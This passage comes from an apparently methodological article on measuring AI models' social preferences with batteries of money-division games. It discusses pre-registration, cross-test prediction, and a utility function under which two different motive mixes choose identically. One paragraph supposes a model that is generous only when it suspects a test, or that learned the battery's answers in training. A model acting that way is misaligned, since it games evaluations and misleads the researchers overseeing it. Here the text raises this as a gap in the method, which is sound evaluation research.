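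Before running the battery, researchers should register which pattern would count as evidence for each motive and how many mismatches they will tolerate. Otherwise they can explain almost any result afterwards by adding a second motive or a change of norm. They should also use choices in some tests to predict choices in the others. Abels and colleagues left out each preference test in turn and predicted its choices from the remaining tests. In a stricter version, they also removed any menu from the remaining tests if its payoffs matched those of a menu in the omitted test. A mixture of motives is worth taking seriously if it predicts choices in the omitted tests better than a single motive does.

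### What a perfect battery would leave open

A model that chose as the altruist would in every test and every wording might have learned those answers in training. Many of the tests above come from published work, and a developer could also train a model directly on the battery. A model that had learned them this way would not necessarily choose like an altruist elsewhere. Researchers can make this less likely by using new games that they keep secret until the test, but training on enough similar games could still teach a model what to do in them.

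The model might also have a motive that depends on something the battery never varies. No choice in the table involves a total above 140 units, so an agent that maximizes ln x + ln y when the total is below 1,000 and takes everything when it's higher would pass as an altruist. So would an agent that is generous only when it suspects a test. Adding choices with totals above 1,000 would expose the first agent, but no finite battery can cover every condition a motive might depend on.

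Some motives agree in every allocation between two people. Consider the utility function

U = a · x + b · y − e · max(y − x, 0) − g · max(x − y, 0),

which combines concern for each player's payoff with a dislike of being behind and of being ahead. The inequity-averse agent has a = 1, b = 0, e = 1 and g = 0.6, so it has no concern for the other's payoff apart from the gap. Another agent has a = 0.7, b = 0.3, e = 1.3 and g = 0.3, so it does have some. When ahead, both agents have utility 0.4x + 0.6y. When behind, both have utility 2x − y. They will make the same choice between any two divisions, at any price and at any stakes.

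Researchers can tell these agents apart only by making further assumptions. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is zero. Abels and colleagues assume that being ahead and being behind are equally unpleasant. Stanley and colleagues raise payoffs and gaps to various powers, without which their model couldn't separate altruism from a dislike of inequality either.

The difference between the two agents doesn't affect how they divide money now. But if further training removed only the dislike of inequality, the first agent would become completely selfish, while the second would still give whenever each unit it gave up was worth more than about 2.33 units to the other player.
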